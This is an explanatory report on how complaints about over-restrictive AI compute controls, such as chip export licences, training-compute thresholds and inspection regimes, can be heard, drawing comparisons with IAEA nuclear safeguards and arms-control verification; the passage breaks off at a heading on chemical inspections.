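# Complaints that AI controls obstruct legitimate development: who can hear them and how

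## What counts as over-restriction, and whom does it harm?

Governments and AI companies restrict access to chips, training runs and models that could lead to dangerous AI systems. These restrictions, or controls, are meant to prevent misuse, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and loss of control, in which an AI system works against human interests and nobody can stop it. Over-restriction occurs when a control blocks, delays or burdens legitimate work more than its protective purpose requires. The places to complain about it are scattered across export control, trade law, weapons treaties, AI statutes and the companies' own access rules.

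Suppose a university group wants to train a weather model for four weeks on sixteen H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which a run of that size would need official approval and monitoring. The group would have to wait for its permit even though a weather model is not the smarter-than-human AI the treaty is meant to prevent.

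Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. A threshold is the figure at which a legal duty begins, and a licence is official permission for an act that the law otherwise forbids. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a training run below 10^22 FLOP needs no permission, a run between 10^22 and 10^24 needs approval and monitoring, and anything larger is illegal. An H100 chip performs at most about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, so sixteen of them running at half that speed would pass 10^22 in about a week and reach roughly 4 × 10^22 in four weeks. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) records a disagreement over whether to count the compute that developers spend on improving a model after its main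 training, or on running it.

### Where controls take effect

The earliest point of restriction is the sale of chips. US rules require companies such as Nvidia and AMD to get a licence before they ship advanced processors to China, Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and some other countries, and Tom's Hardware's *U.S. delays Nvidia, AMD AI GPU export licenses to Middle East* described applications that were delayed or went unanswered. King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), in Saudi Arabia, is a buyer subject to those rules. insideHPC's *‘Shaheen III’* (2022) reported that the manufacturer said the university's new supercomputer would be fully operational in 2023. A year later, Lee (2023), in *HPC / AI Activities at KAUST & the Middle East*, gave 2024 as the date for the part with the AI chips. KAUST's *Top-ranked Arab university unveils Middle East’s most powerful supercomputer* (2025)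 announced that the university took ownership of those 2,800 chips in October 2025, under the conditions of a US export licence, with research use to follow in early 2026. None of the three documents explains the delay. The licence may explain most of the delay or hardly any of it, since big machines run late for many other reasons.

A group that cannot buy chips can rent time on someone else's, usually through a cloud company, but controls can also restrict access to rented chips and shared university machines. KAUST's *High-Performance Computing Systems Procedures for Terms and Conditions of Usage* (2024) places the university's computers under US export rules and appends a list of countries by tier.

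The next set of controls applies to training runs. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the resulting duties, including risk assessment, mitigation and the reporting of serious incidents. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used 10^26, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites as a leading example of a compute threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. These thresholds trigger paperwork and precautions, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would go further and let only developers who submit to oversight carry out potentially risky frontier runs.

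Controls on release come after training. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy that requires stronger security and deployment controls once a model reaches a stated level of capability. These policies and the EU and US thresholds set out what developers should do as capability rises, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that they do little to determine who may use the resulting model. Developers mostly decide that themselves through filters, account checks and access tiers, though governments can also intervene, as the US did in June 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

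At each of these points, a person or software has to sort permitted work from prohibited work. A false positive is legitimate work treated as prohibited or dangerous, like the weather model, and a false negative is prohibited or dangerous work allowed through. Outsiders rarely learn how often either happens. In *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) warned California's policymakers that a single threshold can produce both errors, because some large models turn out to pose few risks while better algorithms make smaller ones more capable than the drafters expected.

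### Five forms of obstruction

The plainest form is outright denial, where an official refuses the licence or a statute forbids the run, and the applicant has something definite to contest. *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026) reports a July 2026 survey for the US-China Business Council, a trade group, in which companies complained about refusals of "deemed export" licences. A company needs one of these licences before it can share controlled technology or source code with a foreign national inside the United States. The companies called the refusals unjustified and said they made it harder to recruit, but the survey gives only the applicants' side.

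Delays can do the same damage as refusals. US regulations give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, 90 days to resolve a licence application or refer it to the president. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey that the Washington think tank CSIS ran in early 2026, found that 56 percent of respondents reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and 54 percent said they had lost business or contracts because of delays. Zheng cites a much lower average of 62 days in 2025 from BIS's reports to Congress, up from 38 in 2023 but still within the limit. Both could be right, because the official average covers every kind of export and, presumably, only completed applications, whereas two-thirds of the CSIS respondents make or supply semiconductors and most sell to China. The CSIS survey also had only 31 respondents,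 reached through industry bodies that want faster licensing, and CSIS concedes that applications for China may need longer review. But the slowdown does not seem to be confined to China. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, in Transport Topics, cites industry figures showing that licence reviews for chip exports to allies such as Canada, Japan and the UK averaged 76 days in the first half of 2025.

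A rule can also be too wide, and prompt, competent administration does not fix that. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is fixed unless the Commission raises it, while the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, so the threshold covers more models each year. Experts also disagree about where to set a limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them set a ceiling on training compute, and the ceilings range a thousandfold, from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and their treaty would forbid a new run of that size. Under two of the other proposals, the same run would fall below even the lower training-compute threshold, which triggers licensing or monitoring. Weil and colleagues think that arguments over the number often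 overlook better tools, such as lighter duties for small firms or a way for developers to earn an exemption after months of harmless deployment.

Inspection can harm a developer in a different way, by exposing its trade secrets even when it gets permission to proceed. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information as a drawback of their own plan, which would at first give inspectors continuing physical access to chips and would support separate verification efforts by the United States and China. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for deep access by independent auditors, includes model weights, training documentation, board minutes and staff emails among the possible sources for an audit. It also notes that a favourable audit could help clear the company in a lawsuit.

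Over-restriction is hardest to document when people abandon work for fear of breaching the controls. Several firms told CSIS that they no longer pursue certain opportunities because they cannot predict the licensing, and one-fifth were restructuring to avoid products in certain export-control categories. KAUST's president similarly signalled that the Saudi university would cut its ties with China if those ties put its supply of American chips at risk, according to GZERO Media's *A Saudi tech institute chooses the US over China*. No agency refused anything in such a case, so there is no decision to appeal. It is also debatable whether this is over-restriction, because Washington may regard a Saudi university's caution about China as an intended effect of the controls.

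### Four complainants

Standing is the right to bring a complaint before a particular body. Courts and tribunals usually grant it to the person a decision addresses or directly harms, so some victims of over-restriction can get it much more easily than others.

A developer or chip exporter is usually best placed to complain, because it made the application, received the answer, and can put a figure on its loss. Its difficulty is more practical, since it will soon need the same officials again. Some firms told CSIS that they had hired lawyers with personal connections at BIS just to learn the status of an application, which smaller companies can less easily afford.

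Customers are one step removed from the licensing decision. When Nvidia or a computer maker applies for a licence to ship to Saudi Arabia, the university waiting for the machine is not the applicant, and a court may regard its loss as a matter between it and its supplier. An independent researcher is further removed. Under KAUST's *GPU/Export-Controlled Component Procurement Procedure*, any student or member of staff who wants a high-performance chip must first pass an export-control check by the university, which promises an answer "as quickly as possible" but sets no deadline. Any refusal comes from the university, not the US government. Likewise, a researcher whom an AI company denies access to a model has a dispute with a private firm, under terms the firm wrote.

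A government can invoke a treaty where a company or a scientist cannot, because treaties mostly bind states to each other, but the treaty must promise something relevant. A government can also act for people who have no forum of their own. Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* observes that export controls can cut off computing power and scientific capacity in countries that have nothing to do with the security concern. It is unclear whether those countries' governments would use their diplomatic influence over one delayed training run.

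### The usual tests

Courts and human-rights bodies commonly ask whether a restriction has a basis in law that people can read and follow, whether it serves a legitimate aim, whether it is necessary (no milder measure would achieve the aim), and whether it is proportionate (the gain justifies the harm). The Global Network Initiative takes these tests from the law on freedom of expression and applies them to AI. It treats proportionality as part of necessity, while many courts consider it separately.

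The weather group's permit would easily pass the first two tests, because the treaty would publish its thresholds and preventing a catastrophe is a legitimate aim. An is-informed letter, a private notice from the Commerce Department telling one company that it now needs a licence for a stated export, has a weaker legal basis because nobody else can read it. In Zheng's survey, 38 percent of companies complained of such non-standard tools. The permit's necessity is more open to dispute. Prior approval would be more than the aim requires if the group could simply declare its purpose and accept a spot check, but it might be necessary if a secret superintelligence project could file the same declaration. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that existing rules rely on developers' own figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. Exporters can also dispute necessity,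 since refusing a licence protects nobody if the sale just moves to a competitor. In Zheng's survey, 82 percent of respondents said that their pending licences covered goods with comparable foreign alternatives, though they have an interest in saying so because they want to sell those goods.

These tests are harder to apply to chips and training runs than to censorship. The Global Network Initiative admits that controls on infrastructure affect expression only indirectly, which makes the required link between threat and restriction harder to show. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) avoids this problem with a test written for computing. A government action that restricts the lawful private use of computing resources, and so infringes rights to property and free expression, must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".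 The Act binds only state and local government and does not affect federal law, so a laboratory in Montana could cite it against a county but not against BIS. It also does not create a body to hear complaints. Montana was the first state to pass such a law, according to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*. Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* records that a similar bill in New Hampshire failed to become law in 2026.

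### Who has to show what

All of this assumes that people can recognise legitimate development, but at the frontier they disagree about what counts. On one view, training a large model is lawful work until someone shows that it is dangerous. Montana's Act comes close to this view for computing in general. Weil and colleagues suggest something similar for openly released models, which they would exempt by default and restrict only if someone shows that they materially increase a specific risk that lighter measures would not contain.

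The opposing view is that a developer must first show that the system is safe. Scher and colleagues hold that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligent AI with human values or what scale of training becomes dangerous, and that a threshold set too high could end in extinction. They therefore set a low threshold and accept losing some of AI's benefits. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

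Let p be the probability that a given run leads to catastrophe, H the harm if it does, and B the benefit of the run. Both camps could agree to block the run when p × H is greater than B, but they disagree about what to assume about p before there is any good evidence. When H is human extinction, even a very small p seems to justify blocking the run. That is the strength of the precautionary case, but also a weakness, because the same reasoning would stop the weather model unless someone is willing to say that its p is practically zero. The survey answers do not help much because they are opinions about AI as a whole and give no p for any particular run. Scher and colleagues in effect treat p as practically zero for everything below 10^22 FLOP by leaving those runs alone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* draws the line far higher, at 10^26 FLOP, and argues that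 the burden would then fall on only a few companies, once or twice a year.

The choice of starting point can decide the outcome of a complaint because it determines which side has to prove its case. That side loses when the evidence is thin, as it usually is for a model that does not exist yet.

### Advice, review and orders

Some bodies that hear complaints can only advise. BIS has six Technical Advisory Committees through which industry could tell officials that a rule was too broad or unclear, though Zheng reports that the bureau has cut most of its contact with them since 2025. CSIS would like an oversight body to track whether BIS meets its deadlines, which it could do without seeing the sensitive contents of any application. Such advice might change the weather group's threshold in a year or two, but it would not get the group its permit.

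A body with a power of review examines the decision itself. In a legality review, it checks whether the authority acted within its powers and followed the required procedure. In a merits review, it considers whether the decision was right and can replace it with a different one. The difference would matter a great deal to the weather group, because an official can follow every step correctly and still misjudge a harmless model.

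The power to order a remedy is also separate. A body that finds a refusal unlawful may only be able to say so, or it may be able to set the refusal aside, compel a new decision by a fixed date or award compensation. Some bodies can also grant interim relief, a temporary order that suspends or narrows the control while the complaint is pending. This may be the only useful remedy for a four-week project whose grant expires in the summer. An authority worried about catastrophe has most reason to resist interim relief, because a later ruling cannot undo a training run completed under a temporary order.

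## Why is obstruction harder to verify than cheating?

A review body needs evidence that a control went too far before it can order a remedy. An inspector who suspects a developer of cheating has to find only one prohibited training run, but a developer who alleges obstruction has to show that its work was harmless, that the control was what stopped it, and that a lighter control would have protected the public equally well. Much of this is hard to show because it concerns events that never happened. Four asymmetries add to the difficulty: who has a duty to look, what traces each kind of error leaves, which error officials get blamed for, and who holds the evidence.

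### Inspectors for one promise only

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, and every party keeps the right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance with the ban through accounting and inspections known as safeguards. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022), their exclusive purpose under Article III is to verify that states keep their obligations, with a view to preventing diversion, the movement of material from peaceful use to weapons. Article IV sets out the right to peaceful use and requires all parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of peaceful equipment, materials and information, but the treaty provides for no inspections to check that they do.

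So the IAEA can conclude that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities, but nobody draws a matching conclusion that the state's peaceful projects went ahead unhampered. That would be hard to establish, because "fullest possible" has no measure like the one the IAEA uses for diversion, where it treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which a state might make a bomb. A supplier that refuses to sell a reactor part can also always say that the sale would have risked helping a weapons programme. Other weapons treaties require inspectors not to hamper civilian industry, but that doesn't settle who should notice if they do.

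US chip controls have a similar gap. Officials look for chips that reach forbidden buyers, while the evidence of needless refusals comes largely from the companies that were refused. The deadline-tracking body that CSIS proposed would fill part of the gap.

### What each error leaves behind

Cheating on nuclear commitments leaves physical traces. IAEA inspectors wipe surfaces with ultraclean cloth, and laboratories can analyse single particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across to work out what people did in the room. If the inspectors miss these traces, a weapons test may still reveal the violation. A university group that reads the permit rules and settles for a smaller weather model leaves no comparable evidence. Even a visible delay, like that of the Saudi university's supercomputer, may have causes other than the controls.

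Iraq's weapons programmes produced both kinds of error. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) recounts that Iraq hid the extent of its nuclear work from the United States before the Gulf War of 1991, and that for years afterwards it concealed most of its biological programme, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. These false negatives influenced a false positive in 2002, when US intelligence agencies concluded, almost entirely by presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction. The lack of direct evidence did not trouble them much, because Iraq was good at concealment. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

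That false positive became public because the United States invaded and then searched the country. Nobody conducts such a search after refusing a chip licence. A wrongful refusal can in principle be discovered, but only if someone looks for it, and usually nobody has a reason to.

### Which mistake officials pay for

An official can expect an inquiry after approving a shipment that ends up in a weapons laboratory, but only a letter from the exporter's lawyer after refusing a harmless one. Suppose that wrongly approving an application would bring the official 100 times as much blame as wrongly refusing it, and let q be the probability that the application is dangerous. An official who wanted only to minimise blame would approve it when 100 × q is less than 1 − q, and so would refuse any application with more than about a 1 percent chance of being dangerous.

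That might be the right policy. If a wrongful approval does 100 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, the official's fears match the public interest, and for the catastrophes that worry supporters of strict AI controls, the ratio could be far higher. Officials restrict too much when the blame is more lopsided than the harm. The pressure also varies between officials. The US export-control office belongs to a department that promotes trade, and large exporters can make a refusal politically risky in a way that a graduate student cannot. Both kinds of pressure encourage delay, because an official who has not yet decided has made neither mistake.

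### Evidence that neither side wants to show

The authority may fear a particular buyer because of an intercepted message or an informant, and could lose that source by disclosing it. The developer knows what its code does, but showing the code could reveal its methods to a competitor. A body that hears a complaint may therefore get only a partial account from each. Inspectors looking for cheating have a similar problem, which Coe and Vaynman use to explain why states rarely agree to limit their weapons.

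Coe and Vaynman argue that mutual fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, does not account for why a state refuses to remove that fear by letting the other side look around. In their model, state B could build a new weapon and state A wants to prevent it. Monitoring must be good enough that B expects to be caught (the transparency requirement), but it must not reveal so much about B's other forces that A would do better to attack or build up its own arms (the security requirement).

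Let λ be the chance that B's secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that monitoring detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. In the model, a finished weapon becomes known at once, so B loses the rewards of the deal with probability λ + τ(1 − λ) per period. If λ is 10 percent and τ is 50 percent, that probability is 55 percent. The more B stands to gain from the weapon, the higher τ has to be, which sets a minimum level of monitoring. The secrets that inspectors would learn set a maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, no deal is possible, even though both states would be better off with one. If transparency did not conflict with security, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

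Negotiators can sometimes reduce that conflict. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union inspect each other's missile facilities anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept such inspections itself. The treaty they signed in 1987 limited access much more tightly. At one factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

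This model fits the dispute over access to AI chips quite well. An inspector who examines what a chip is running might also see the trained AI system, the developer's methods and customers' data, which are all on the same machines. The equivalent of the factory sensor would be a device that reports only how many operations a cluster has performed. However, the model is about military advantage, and many of the secrets are commercial. A developer may resist inspection for fear of a rival company, even where inspection would not affect the balance of power.

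The model helps much less with over-restriction because it omits the harm from limiting civilian work, and A never receives a false alarm about an innocent B. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge both omissions in footnotes. In one, they observe that the great powers between the world wars could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Nobody would then have had to tell a tractor factory from a tank factory, and spies might have been enough to catch violators, but the civilian economy would have lost its vehicles.

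Similarly, if every training run above a low compute ceiling is illegal, inspectors need to know only a run's size and don't have to examine the developer's code. If weather models were exempt, somebody would have to check that a run really was training one. Developers who want narrower controls may therefore have to accept more intrusive inspection, and some would probably prefer the broader rule.

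### The same chip for different work

That check would be harder for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares 24 weapons technologies on two scales, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical properties, how people develop it, where and how they deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which determines how much else an inspector would learn while checking it.

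Vaynman and Volpe find the prospects for arms control worst when a technology is widely used and its military uses are hard to distinguish from its civilian ones. They call this combination the dead zone. States need close inspection to detect cheating on such a technology, but close inspection exposes too much sensitive information. Vaynman and Volpe place cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970 in the dead zone. The only arms control agreement they find for this group is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has had serious verification problems.

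Their account of anti-satellite weapons includes what could have become a large case of over-restriction. In talks that began in 1978, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the US Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems, since a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Americans insisted that the Shuttle was civilian but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this. They had to prove that its purpose was harmless, which is roughly the position of a developer whose training run exceeds a threshold.

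Civilian and military nuclear technology are just as hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear technology has few uses and is mostly kept apart from other industry, so inspectors learn little about anything else. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. They also saw a benefit in inspection, since it would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

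Vaynman and Volpe excluded components such as microprocessors from their comparison, so applying their findings to AI chips is an extrapolation. They expect that most of the technologies they left out would count as both indistinguishable and highly integrated, but warn that states may have no treaties on them simply because they had little to gain from one. A data-centre chip does badly on three of the four tests of distinguishability. It looks the same whatever it is running, permitted and prohibited models go through similar stages of development, and converting it can be as quick as loading another program.

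Deployment is more promising, because the largest training runs need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, usually at a small number of sites. The individual chip seems to fall in the dead zone, while the biggest clusters are somewhat closer to nuclear plants, where states have accepted inspectors, although a large cluster may also serve thousands of ordinary customers. Technology is also not the only factor. In a book on arms control, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can lead adversaries to accept intensive verification.

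Many AI controls also draw a different line from the one between military and civilian use. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would prohibit a company's civilian project to build a superintelligence but let an army train a small weather model without seeking permission.

### How many false alarms inspectors accept

The IAEA sets numerical targets for both kinds of error. Suppose a store holds 100 containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each. A state that wanted 8 kilograms would have to empty four. The IAEA's formula for the number to check is n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), where N is the number of containers, D is the number the state would have to empty, and β is the accepted chance that inspectors check none of the emptied ones. The IAEA commonly uses detection levels of 20, 50 and 90 percent, which here would mean checking 6, 16 or 44 containers. The actual chance of detection can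 be lower, because an instrument may fail to recognise a tampered container.

A false alarm occurs when the statistics suggest that material is missing although nobody has diverted any. The IAEA generally chooses a small probability for false alarms and gives 1 percent as its example. The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary said that the figure was usually 5 percent or less. Both editions explain that keeping it low limits the number of discrepancies inspectors must investigate. Operators benefit too, but neither edition gives that as a reason. All of these figures are planning values for particular statistical tests, not a record of how often the IAEA's overall judgement of a country has been right.

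With the same instruments, reducing either false alarms or missed losses usually increases the other. Suppose a plant's measurement errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 kilogram. An inspector who investigates every discrepancy above 2 kilograms will raise a false alarm in about 5 percent of honest inventories and catch a real loss of 3 kilograms 84 percent of the time. Raising the limit to 3 kilograms cuts false alarms to about 0.3 percent, but the inspector will then catch the same loss only 50 percent of the time. Reducing both errors requires better measurements.

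### Sorting computing workloads

AI inspectors would have to sort workloads, the jobs people run on computers, without a measure as definite as the kilogram. They could look at the power a chip draws, its memory use and its traffic with other chips. Training a large model tends to repeat one cycle of calculation and synchronisation many thousands of times, whereas answering users' questions produces a more irregular pattern. Inspectors may find it easier to infer a job's size than its purpose from these signals, since an AI weather model also trains in repeated cycles.

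Someone cheating could split up a run or disguise it, and an honest researcher with an unusual method may look like a cheat. Error rates measured on cooperative users would therefore be a poor guide to performance against people trying to hide. Regulators have no operating record to use instead because they still rely on developers' own figures.

A hypothetical example shows how accurate such a system would need to be. Suppose developers declare 10,000 workloads, 10 of which are violations, and a classifier detects 95 percent of violations and wrongly flags 5 percent of legitimate workloads. On average, it will flag 9.5 violations and about 500 of the 9,990 legitimate workloads. Fewer than 2 percent of its flags will be correct, because legitimate workloads far outnumber violations.

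| False-alarm rate | Legitimate workloads flagged | Violations flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 500 | 9.5 | 1.9% |
| 1% | about 100 | 9.5 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 9.5 | 49% |

Even with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, which the IAEA uses as an example, more than nine in ten flags would be false. Adding a second test with the original error rates would raise the share of flags that are real from under 2 percent to about 27 percent, but only if the two tests made mistakes independently. An unusual research method would probably cause a false alarm on both.

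The harm from false alarms depends on how long they delay the work. If an inspector resolves each one by telephone in an hour, 500 false alarms delay developers by about 500 hours in total. If each one stops the job for two weeks, the total is about 19 years of project time. Developers that run many workloads would be flagged repeatedly. A laboratory that declares 50 legitimate workloads a year would have a 92 percent chance of at least one false alarm at the 5 percent rate, compared with 5 percent at the 0.1 percent rate.

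An authority that cares only about catching cheats still has a reason to reduce false positives. Coe and Vaynman note that a modest rate of false positives would not change their results much, but that agreements become harder to sustain as the rate rises, because a state that complies may be punished anyway. Likewise, a laboratory should have less to gain from obeying a rule if it may be punished despite obeying.

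### What could be counted

The simplest indicator of obstruction is the denial rate, the share of applications that an agency refuses. It depends heavily on who applies. Suppose an agency refuses 200 of 1,000 applications, or 20 percent. If 150 of the refused applicants do not reapply the next year, and nothing else changes, the agency will refuse 50 of 850, or about 6 percent. It will seem more lenient, although it has only discouraged people from applying. A high rate is also ambiguous, because it could mean that many applicants are dangerous.

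Waiting times are easy to record and hard to dispute when everyone agrees on when the wait begins. But an average of only finished cases omits pending applications, which may include the longest waits. Officials can also lower the average by sending back incomplete applications or refusing applications faster. A useful record would show how many applications remained undecided after 30, 90 and 180 days for each type of product and destination, though long waits could still reflect difficult cases.

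Reversal rates measure how often a review body overturns the decisions that people challenge. They come closer to showing actual mistakes, but challenged decisions are not a representative sample. A large exporter can pay lawyers to contest a refusal, while a student may change topic instead. If a court overturns only 2 percent of the refusals it reviews, the officials may be very accurate, or the judges may be deferring to secret evidence that they cannot assess. A body that can review only whether a refusal was lawful would also leave some mistaken refusals in place.

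An audit could avoid some of this selection because nobody would have to complain first. Independent reviewers would draw refusals at random, read the full files, including the secret parts, and decide each case again without seeing the original answer. If they disagreed with 12 refusals out of 100, the true rate of disagreement would probably be between 7 and 20 percent, so the audit would give only a rough figure unless the sample were large. The reviewers could also be wrong, and since the refused projects never went ahead, no outcome would show who had judged better.

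The audit would also miss everyone who never applied. Only surveys are likely to reach those people, and respondents have reasons to exaggerate. The reviewers would need a random sample of approvals too, because officials who knew that only their refusals might be reopened would have a reason to approve doubtful cases.

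## How do weapons treaties handle complaints of obstruction?

Governments have argued about over-restriction since the 1960s, because nuclear, chemical and biological weapons all depend on materials that civilian industry also uses. The main treaty on each type of weapon requires its parties to avoid hampering peaceful work. A government can object that international inspectors are disrupting its industry or that another government has refused to sell it something. Most formal complaint procedures deal with inspectors. Refused sales cause longer and angrier disputes, but none of the three treaties sets up a body that can overturn a refusal.

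### The nuclear bargain

Article III(3) of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) requires that safeguards, including inspections, comply with Article IV and avoid hampering the parties' economic or technological development or their cooperation in peaceful nuclear activities. The IAEA had already accepted this duty in 1965, before the treaty existed, in its rules for inspecting individual plants and shipments.

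Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty covers relations between the parties, giving them a right to peaceful use of nuclear energy and a duty to facilitate exchange. Its first paragraph calls the right "inalienable" and rules out discrimination, but only for states that respect the bans in Articles I and II on spreading and acquiring nuclear weapons. A supplier can cite that condition when it refuses a sale. Article III(2) makes some refusals compulsory by forbidding the parties to supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover the material.

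The NPT has no clause on settling disputes. A state that cannot buy a reactor part can protest at the review conference, which the parties normally hold every five years. Decisions there usually need consensus, so the supplier can usually block any decision that criticizes it.

### When nuclear inspectors go too far

Complaints about inspectors have a clearer route. Each party without nuclear weapons must conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Most of these agreements follow the model in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), better known as INFCIRC/153. Under paragraph 4, the IAEA must avoid hampering a state's development or causing "undue interference" in its peaceful activities, particularly in the running of its plants. Paragraph 8 limits the IAEA to the minimum information it needs. A state can also keep its most sensitive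 design documents on its own premises, where inspectors may read them.

Suppose inspectors want a fuel factory to stop production for one day a month so that they can count its stock. The factory's owner has no right to complain to the IAEA, but the government does. Paragraph 20 entitles the government to consultations, and paragraph 21 lets it put the question to the IAEA's 35-state Board of Governors and join the discussion. Fisher and Mayhew (2023), in *Safeguards Non-Compliance and the Utility of Arbitration Under Safeguards Agreements*, report that the negotiators considered the right to join the discussion the most important part of paragraph 21, because it extends to states without a seat on the Board.

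If talks fail, either the government or the IAEA can demand arbitration under paragraph 22. Each names one arbitrator, and those two elect a chair. If a seat is still empty after 30 days, either side can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to fill it. Two of the three arbitrators must agree, and their decision binds both sides. The clause does not list what they can order. Whether interference is "undue" is a question of degree, so the arbitrators would presumably have to judge whether the monthly stoppage was necessary, which is close to merits review.

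The factory's lost income is harder to recover. Paragraph 15 lets an IAEA member reclaim extraordinary expenses caused by a specific IAEA request, but only if the IAEA agreed in advance to pay them. Paragraph 17 requires claims for other damage to be settled under international law but doesn't name a court to hear them.

A complaint also does not stop the inspectors. Under paragraph 18, if the Board decides that an action is essential and urgent to verify that nobody has diverted nuclear material, it can call on the state to take that action without delay, even during a dispute. The factory might therefore have to keep stopping its production line until the arbitrators ruled.

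Paragraph 22 excludes the most serious disputes from arbitration, those over a finding by the Board, under paragraph 19, that the IAEA "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The Board does not have to find that any diversion took place, so an innocent state with poor records could receive such a finding. The state would have a right to reassure the Board beforehand, but it could not appeal to a tribunal afterwards. Fisher and Mayhew point out that the wording could even cover a country where a war kept inspectors away.

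According to Fisher and Mayhew, the negotiating states made this exception because they did not want arbitration to weaken the IAEA's power to judge non-compliance. Another argument for it is that a guilty state could use months of hearings to hide material. The drawback is that arbitrators cannot correct the most damaging mistake the Board could make. An AI treaty with the same clause would let a government contest how often inspectors visited a data centre, but not a finding that the inspectors were unable to rule out a secret training run.

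### Why nobody has gone to arbitration

When Fisher and Mayhew wrote, neither a state nor the IAEA had used the arbitration clause. The IAEA had reported six states to the UN Security Council for non-compliance (Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria), and Fisher and Mayhew think arbitration was unavailable in all six cases. Not all of these states were resisting inspection. Romania's new government asked for a special inspection in 1992 because it suspected that the Ceaușescu regime had secretly reprocessed a small amount of plutonium.

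In lesser disputes, Fisher and Mayhew think each side would risk too much by going to a tribunal. The IAEA would lose credibility if the ruling went against it. A state that lost might look petulant, and one that won might encourage others to bring weak cases. Fisher and Mayhew believe private diplomacy has mostly worked. Their example of a dispute that might justify arbitration is a complaint by the IAEA against a state that has long hindered its inspectors. The absence of cases suggests that few governments have found inspections intolerable, but it could also mean that governments settled for less than a tribunal would have given them.

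Iran has pursued its complaints politically. Article 4 of its agreement with the IAEA includes the usual duty not to hamper its development. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance, and Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear facilities soon afterwards. Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, recounts that Iran then accused the IAEA's director general of partiality. If the Board made its finding under Iran's equivalent of paragraph 19, Iran could not have taken it to arbitration. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program* reports that the IAEA has done almost no safeguards work in the country since 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel launched new attacks.

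States do use a simpler remedy, which is to object to an individual inspector. Paragraph 9 lets them do this at any time without giving a reason, and the IAEA must then propose someone else. States can use this right to exclude inspectors they distrust, but also to remove those who know their plants best. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, condemned the step as disproportionate but acknowledged that the agreement formally permitted it. The director general can refer repeated refusals to the Board if they impede inspections.

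### Chemical secrets and surprise inspections

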